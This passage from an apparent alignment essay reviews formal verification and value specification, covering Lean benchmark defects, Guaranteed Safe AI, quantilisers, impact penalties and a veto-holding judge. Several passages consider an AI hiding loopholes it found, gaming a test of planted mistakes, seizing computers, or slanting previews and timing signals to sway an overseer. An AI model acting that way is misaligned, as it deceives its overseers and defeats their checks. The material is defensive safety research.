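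These figures suggest that a search for easy proofs could have exposed only the three weak statements. A search for disproofs might have exposed the four impossible ones, but AlphaProof disproved none of the 100 statements in ten runs at each of two levels of effort. Neither search would reveal the other seven.

Even a success that isn't suspicious needs interpretation. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) ran an AI agent on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems, and it settled nine for a few hundred dollars each. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, report that the nine statements belonged to seven problems, and that only four of these were unambiguously solved. One of the other three used the word "density", which has several meanings. The agent disproved the claim under one meaning and proved it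 under another, and the claim remains open under a third.

### Statements that are impossible or vacuous

Ammanamanchi and colleagues searched for defects in five widely used collections of Lean problems. They checked 13 published versions, containing about 10,000 problems in total, with programs that detect known hazards, such as a division whose divisor could be zero. The programs produced 4,833 findings, and for 398 of them a computer could certify a serious defect, such as a counterexample, contradictory conditions or an unsound axiom.

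Half of the 398 came from one collection that included unproved statements as axioms, so a prover could cite them instead of proving anything. The totals also aren't error rates, because the same problem can appear in several versions and trigger several warnings, and many warnings may be harmless.

One defective problem defined N as the shortest period of a sequence by requiring that no smaller number be a period. But 0 counts as a period in Lean, because shifting a sequence by no places leaves it unchanged. No sequence could meet the condition, so any conclusion followed from it.

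The researchers also corrected 20 problems that were impossible as written. Two AI provers had solved none of the originals, but after the corrections one solved three and the other two. A prover that only looks for proofs can't distinguish an impossible problem from a hard one, which is a reason to have it look for disproofs too.

Asking a language model to read the statements was less precise. On 92 problems with known labels, GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the errors, but only 24% of the errors it reported were real. A counterexample is more useful than such a report because a computer can confirm it. Browning and colleagues combined the two approaches in their audit of the Annals statements, telling the AI that a simpler proof or disproof than the paper's would be a wonderful outcome.

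### A hard solution to the wrong problem

In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, an AI agent that writes proofs in ordinary language, on the 700 Erdős problems then listed as open. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, report that mathematicians reached a definite verdict on 200 of its answers:

| Verdict | Answers |
|---|---|
| Wrong | 137 |
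| Correct, but for an unintended reading of the problem | 50 |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 |

Of the 63 correct answers, 50 didn't address the intended problem. Most of these failures happened because Aletheia didn't know the website's conventions for technical terms, which is a fault in its instructions more than in the problems.

Many of the 50 were trivial, which was a warning, but there was no such warning with problem 75. The problem is to find an infinite network that needs a certain infinite number of colours if linked points must have different colours, while every finite part of it contains a large group of points with no links between them. Aletheia found a substantial argument that, after a repair, guarantees an unlinked group containing at least a quarter of the points in each finite part. Outside experts then pointed out that the network should also have had a limited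 number of points. The website had accurately copied the problem from a 1995 paper in which Erdős himself had left out the limit.

Feng and colleagues found that the longest and hardest stage was working out whether each solution was new and answered the intended question. Formal proof doesn't help with this.

### Searching for plans instead of proofs

Designers could use a value specification in the same way. They would ask an AI for the plan with the highest score and read it without carrying it out. If the plan was horrible, they would know that something was wrong before any AI acted on the specification.

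People checking a specification would have more trouble than mathematicians in recognising a suspicious success. Mathematicians have a rough idea of how hard a problem is, so a one-page proof of a famous conjecture surprises them. A high-scoring plan is not surprising, because the search was meant to find one. People have to judge the plan itself, and a plan that scores well under a wrong specification may look good. They would notice a proposal to shorten a hospital's waiting list by refusing to let patients join it, but they might miss the same effect in a plan with 200 small changes to the rules, each of which seemed sensible. If the specification rewards whatever people approve of, the search will even favour persuasive plans.

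A closer counterpart to an easy proof would be a high score that doesn't depend on what it should. Suppose an AI proved that some action scores above 0.9 under QACI without assuming anything about what the person would answer. The score would have to come from something other than the person's answers, such as a careless rule for missing answers. Designers could ask for such proofs without deciding whether the action was good.

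The search also needs an estimate of the score. Lean checks whether a proof has succeeded, but even Lean has had faults. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe at least three apparent proofs by the AI system DeepSeek-Prover-V2 that passed without a proper check because of a bug, since repaired. For most plans, the AI would have only Û, its own estimate, which is probably much easier to exploit than Lean. A terrible plan at the top of the list could therefore come from a mistake in the estimate rather than in the specification. Finding that mistake would still be useful, because the AI would later act on the same estimate.

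A search that finds nothing is weak evidence that a specification has no mistakes. In early runs with modest budgets, three AI systems proved none of 100 open statements that the Formal Conjectures project had set aside as a test. Formal proofs now exist for 13 of them. Similarly, a larger search or a better AI may find a loophole that an earlier search missed.

The AI must also report what it finds. A prover gets credit only by showing its proof, so it can't exploit a loophole without revealing it. An AI searching for plans could find a loophole but submit a plan that doesn't use it, if it expected to benefit from the loophole later. It would be safer to have a different AI do the search from the one that will pursue the goal, and to reward the searcher for each mistake that people confirm. Designers could also plant 20 mistakes and count how many the searcher reports. If it reported few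 of them, that would show that the search was poor or dishonest. Reporting most of them would be reassuring only about similar mistakes, and an AI that recognised the test might report the planted mistakes and withhold others.

The method would work best on parts of a specification whose correct behaviour people already know. For QACI's physics, they could ask an AI for two states where the formula places the second in the future of the first, although the first can't lead to it. It would probably find the example of the two branches. For Loc, they could ask for programs that satisfy the equations but read the wrong bits. Neither search needs a score, and a person can check the result. Mistakes like these are translation errors, which accounted for about 87% of the classified fixes in Formal Conjectures.

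Designers should also be able to spot a reversed sign or a missing requirement, because the best-scoring plan would probably be absurd. To check whether the specification is too strict, they could take a plan that everyone considers good and ask the AI to prove that the plan scores badly.

Mistakes in what the writers intended would be much harder to catch. If they have a wrong idea of how people should deliberate, the best-scoring plan may be what they hoped for, and readers who share the idea will approve the plan. Simulators in another universe could also go undetected, since they would answer honestly until the real decision.

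## Narrower specifications and more cautious optimisers

Some mistakes in a complete value specification would probably remain after every check. Designers can respond by writing a specification that settles fewer questions, or by giving the AI less freedom to exploit the mistakes.

### Specifying limits instead of values

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed that a powerful AI should affect the world only through outputs that have passed a formal check. The check has three components:

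- A **world model** describes mathematically how an output would affect the AI's surroundings.
- A **safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** proves that the output meets the specification according to the model, or proves a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks safety specifications from level 0 to level 7. Level 3 consists of hand-written rules for limited properties, such as a robot not colliding with anything. Level 7 would encode everything people might want in every context, which is what a complete value specification attempts. Designers who can't validate a level 7 specification could still use a lower-level one.

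An output can also satisfy a safety specification completely, and once it is safe enough, the AI gains nothing by searching further. Dalrymple and colleagues rule out unbounded scores for this reason. A utility function, by contrast, always gives the AI a reason to look for a slightly better plan, even where the highest estimates contain the largest errors.

The proof is only as good as the world model. Suppose someone proves that the AI will meet its specification for *n* steps, and the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step. The AI will then meet the specification in the real world with a probability of at least

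(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is 0.001, this is about 90% for 100 steps but 37% for 1,000. The proof can't supply ε, which has to come from evidence about the world.

The model can be reliable without being precise. It could list everything a pedestrian might do next, and the verifier could check that a robot avoids them in every case. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) gives a biological example. To guarantee that a virus can't infect people, researchers could check whether any of its proteins could get it into a human cell. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, but it wouldn't require simulating a whole body.

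Ammann also describes a design that needs proofs about only the next few steps. An advanced AI might run a power grid with a simpler controller as backup. The verifier repeatedly checks that the backup could still return the grid to safety, and gives it control before that stops being true. Designers have to define the states from which the backup can recover, but they don't need a formal account of every good way to run a grid.

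### Whether there is anything to specify

Galois, a software company specialising in formal verification, accepts that the core functions of most systems follow some formal specification, but doubts that most systems have a precise and coherent specification of everything they do. Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* argues that compilers, cryptographic libraries and the small cores of some operating systems are exceptions. They have clear boundaries and simple mathematical descriptions, and people broadly agree about what they should do.

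The PDF document format isn't another exception, even though it has an official standard and works on a billion devices. Programs that read PDFs try to repair faulty documents, and each does so slightly differently. Galois spent several years formalising the format, but the resulting specification neither matched existing readers nor settled what they should do. For most documents in a large collection, the researchers couldn't say whether they were good or bad.

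People's values are surely less tidy than a document format. Galois expects AI to make proofs easy to produce. It predicts that engineers will then quickly verify every compiler and get stuck, because even AI systems like Claude can't tell people what to want.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer that designers can sometimes specify a whole system when they can't specify its parts. Nobody can formally define what makes an image show a pedestrian, but a car's designers can still require it not to hit anything. This is a good answer for cars, but the corresponding requirement for an AI that affects a whole society would be much closer to a complete account of what people value.

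Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that even small neural networks are far too large for useful proofs. Ammann largely agrees, but says the proofs would concern the world model and the AI's outputs instead of the network. Hatfield-Dodds also argues that someone would still have to show that the world model matches reality. Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* points out that physics, chemistry and biology are far from having a complete set of symbolic rules.

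Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model lets outsiders see and challenge them. This is a good reason to write the model down, but it doesn't make the model accurate.

Hatfield-Dodds and Steve Omohundro disagreed about machines that synthesise DNA. Hatfield-Dodds understood an earlier proposal to require a proof that each sequence was safe for humans, and thought such a proof would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro, who co-wrote the proposal, replied under Ammann's post that a biosafety board would supply a list of permitted sequences, and that the only guarantee needed was that the machine made nothing else. A computer can easily check whether a sequence is on a list, but biologists still have to decide which sequences belong on it.

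Another commenter, apparently Hatfield-Dodds, complained that supporters use closed, well-understood settings to show that the approach is feasible, but cite the dangers of advanced AI in general to show that it is important. Ammann largely agrees that the approach has a limited scope, and says that it doesn't suit chatbots and doesn't try to give a highly advanced AI the right goals. It would be most useful in areas such as power grids, supply chains and secure software, where it could limit the damage done by an AI with the wrong goal.

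### The programme by 2026

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has tried to put these ideas into practice through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme. Its web page describes several changes of plan. The programme originally aimed to use AI in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified gatekeeper.

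In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), the programme's director, David Dalrymple, explained why he had cancelled the search for a team to develop specialised AI for this work. General models had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire most of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million to software tools for modelling and proof. It later also dropped a planned phase on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity.

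Nora Ammann has since replaced Dalrymple as director. In the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), she writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme, which will end in 2027, now focuses on tools that let many AI agents produce verified software.

ARIA also recognises in the plan that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and their assumptions. It is therefore funding ways to show human reviewers edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. These would help with validation, but reviewers would still need to recognise a bad case.

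### Goals based on tomorrow's answers

A safety specification limits what an AI may do but doesn't tell it which permitted action to choose. Designers could have the AI choose the action it predicts a particular person would rate highest after an hour's thought. They can check such predictions against the person's real ratings, which is why Taylor preferred them to formal definitions of concepts.

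Suppose two equally credible programs predict a person's answers to ten questions. One gives each correct answer a probability of 80%, and the other gives it 40%. After all ten, the evidence favours the better program by 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1. Developers can also keep checking after the AI starts work. If the person reviews 300 randomly chosen actions and the AI predicted every rating correctly, its error rate is probably below 1%. The review could still miss a rare disaster, but it has a good chance of catching ordinary mistakes.

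Soares thought such predictions would probably be the best basis for the goals of the first very powerful AI systems, but he was concerned that predicting how someone will plan requires the AI to do something like planning itself. If it simulates planners in enough detail, they may have aims of their own and try to influence the world outside the simulation. Relying only on predictors with good records might stop the simulated planners from gaining much power, but Soares wanted a second safeguard, which would require a better theory of how such planners reason.

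Kosoy was more worried about the person, because people are unreliable judges, and compared optimising their short-term preferences to giving an ape the controls of nuclear missiles. An AI that maximises approval might also discover extremely persuasive ideas. Kosoy thought such an AI would have less reason to seize power than one with a goal about the whole world, but it could still do great harm.

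In the notation used earlier, a short-term goal makes the difference between U and Û easier to measure, because people can supply U by answering the question. But it may also increase the difference between V and U, since an hour's thought is a poor substitute for ideal reflection. Someone still has to show that actions people approve of today will together lead to a future they would want.

### Treating the written goal as evidence

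Designers could also keep an imperfect written goal but tell the AI not to take it literally. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed this in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). Their robot assumes that the designers wrote a goal that works well in the situations they had in mind. If *t* is the true goal and *g* is the written one, the robot assumes that

probability of writing g ∝ e^(β × true value, according to t, of what g leads to in those situations)

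Here β measures how carefully the designers chose. The robot combines this with its prior to estimate the true goal.

For example, designers want a robot to reach a target, preferably over dirt rather than grass. Their practice maps contain only dirt and grass. They score each square of dirt 0 and each square of grass −1, and lava gets 0 because nobody thought about it. On a new map, the robot can cross two squares of lava or take a detour over four squares of grass. The lava route scores 0 and the detour scores −4, so a robot that follows the scores literally will cross the lava.

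Now suppose the robot assigns equal probability to the true value of a lava square being −20, 0 or 2. The practice maps had no lava, so the written goal would have worked equally well on them in all three cases and is no evidence about which value is right. The average is −6 per square, so the robot expects −12 from the lava route and takes the detour.

This depends on the prior. If the possibilities were −10, 0 and 10, the average would be 0 and the robot would cross the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore also made their robot avoid risks. A robot that compares worst cases would weigh −20 for the lava against −4 for the grass and still take the detour. In their simulations, this approach reduced both harmful side effects and the exploitation of badly written rewards. In 2016, Taylor had suggested a similar method that seeks a tolerable result under a range of priors and theories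 of human error.

The designers still need to check that the range of possible goals includes the right one, and that the AI knows which situations they considered. If the true goal isn't in the range, more evidence may only make the AI more confident in a wrong one. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a person and an AI share a goal that only the person knows, has a similar weakness. It gives the AI a reason to ask questions and accept correction, but as Dalrymple and colleagues point out, it also needs assumptions about how people's behaviour relates to what they want.

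Inverse reward design would be harder to apply to QACI than to a robot navigating a map. The robot can calculate where its written goal leads on a practice map, but nobody can calculate which action QACI recommends, even in a familiar situation. QACI's designers have examined only small pieces of the formula, and an AI that took this into account would have to be cautious about almost everything a powerful AI could do.

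### Choosing from the best ordinary actions

A quantiliser limits the harm from a wrong score without trying to correct the score. Taylor introduced the method in a 2016 paper. Designers first choose a source of ordinary actions, such as a model of what people would do in the AI's place. The AI ranks these actions and picks at random from the best fraction, *q*. No action becomes more than 1/*q* times likelier than before, so for any kind of harm,

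expected harm ≤ (1 ÷ q) × expected harm from an ordinary action

The bound holds even if the ranking is completely wrong, because it already allows for every harmful action being in the best-scoring fraction. It requires only an estimate of how harmful ordinary actions are, whereas the earlier bound on the AI's expected error required someone to measure that error.

Suppose one ordinary action in ten million would be a disaster, and the estimated scores follow a normal distribution:

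| Fraction the AI picks from | Average estimated score, in standard deviations above the mean | Greatest chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| All actions | 0 | 1 in 10,000,000 |
| Best 10% | 1.75 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Best 1% | 2.67 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Best 0.1% | 3.37 | 1 in 10,000 |

An AI that chose the best of a million actions would get an average estimated score of 4.86. Picking from the best 1% achieves more than half that score, with a known limit on the risk.

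Designers would have to justify the figure of one in ten million. People may rarely do anything disastrous, but a learned model of people could sometimes produce actions that no person would take. If one in 10,000 of the model's actions is a disaster, the limit for the best 1% rises to one in 100.

Repeated choices also weaken the guarantee. If an AI makes ten choices in a row, each from the best 10%, some sequences can become 10¹⁰ times as likely as they were in ordinary behaviour. It would be safer to choose once among complete plans. But a source of ordinary plans might contain nothing good enough for a very hard problem, such as curing a disease that no researcher has been able to cure, and in that case lowering *q* won't help.

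### Preserving other abilities

Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed a different restraint in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020). The AI pays a penalty whenever an action changes how well it could pursue other goals. In simplified form,

adjusted score = task score − λ × total change in what the AI could achieve for other goals

where the comparison is with doing nothing, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Gains count as well as losses, which discourages the AI from acquiring power. Suppose λ is 0.5, and the designers have chosen three other goals for a delivery robot:

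| Action | Task score | Changes for the three other goals | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the short route and break a vase | 10 | 0, 0, −4 | 8 |
| Take the longer route | 9 | 0, 0, 0 | 9 |
| Take over the building's computers first | 12 | +3, +4, +4 | 6.5 |

The robot takes the longer route. If λ were 0.1, taking over the computers would score highest, at 10.9, so the designers would need to set λ high enough before the AI acted.

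The other goals needn't describe what people value. In small simulated worlds, Turner and colleagues found that randomly generated goals were enough to make an AI cautious while still letting it complete its task. For example, it avoided pushing a box into a corner where nobody could retrieve it. Later experiments used larger worlds based on the Game of Life, and preserving the AI's ability to pursue a single random goal prevented many side effects, though not all.

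This is useful for designers who can't validate a value specification, because they can run and test the other goals. But it gives them no guarantee comparable to a quantiliser's bound. An AI could harm someone without changing its own ability to pursue any of the chosen goals. Stuart Armstrong has described how an AI might build a second machine to do the work while keeping its own abilities the same. The comparison with doing nothing can also fail, since an AI driving a car on a motorway can't safely do nothing.

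### A last judge

The remaining safeguard is to let a person see the result before the AI acts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considered this in his 2004 proposal for coherent extrapolated volition, in which an AI would work out what people would want if they knew more and thought better, and would act where their wishes agreed. A "last judge" would look at the predicted outcome and could veto it but not edit it, because a judge who could edit it might impose personal preferences on everyone else.

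A simple calculation shows the value of a veto and why the AI shouldn't get repeated attempts. Suppose a specification has a 30% chance of leading to a terrible outcome, and the judge would wrongly approve 5% of such outcomes. The risk falls to 0.3 × 0.05 = 1.5%. But if the AI may submit up to 20 different proposals, and a wrong specification makes all of them terrible, the chance that at least one gets through is

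1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

The overall risk is then about 19%, even if the AI isn't trying to deceive anyone. The risk could be higher with an AI that learned from each refusal.

The 5% figure assumes that the judge understands the outcome. If the judge missed faults as often as the programmers who approved 51% of incorrect assertions, a single veto would reduce the risk only from 30% to about 15%. Nobody can inspect a million years of history, so the judge would see a selection or a summary. The AI that produces it might leave out the important part, or might have predicted the future wrongly. Christiano's work on eliciting latent knowledge is relevant because judges need truthful answers about what they aren't shown.

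The AI could also use the presentation to influence the judge. For verified technical solutions, Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI can then only give the answer or decline, which limits it to one bit of influence. One commenter pointed out that the AI could still signal through its response time. A preview of the future has no uniquely correct form, so this remedy wouldn't prevent the AI from choosing a persuasive one.

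Even a judge who understands the preview perfectly may reject a good future, because it could depend on moral conclusions that people haven't yet reached. Someone from a few centuries ago might have vetoed a world in which women vote and people of different religions marry. The judge is most reliable on outcomes that people would condemn under almost any moral view, such as everyone's death. For subtler outcomes, a veto substitutes the judge's present values for the reflection that the specification was meant to follow.
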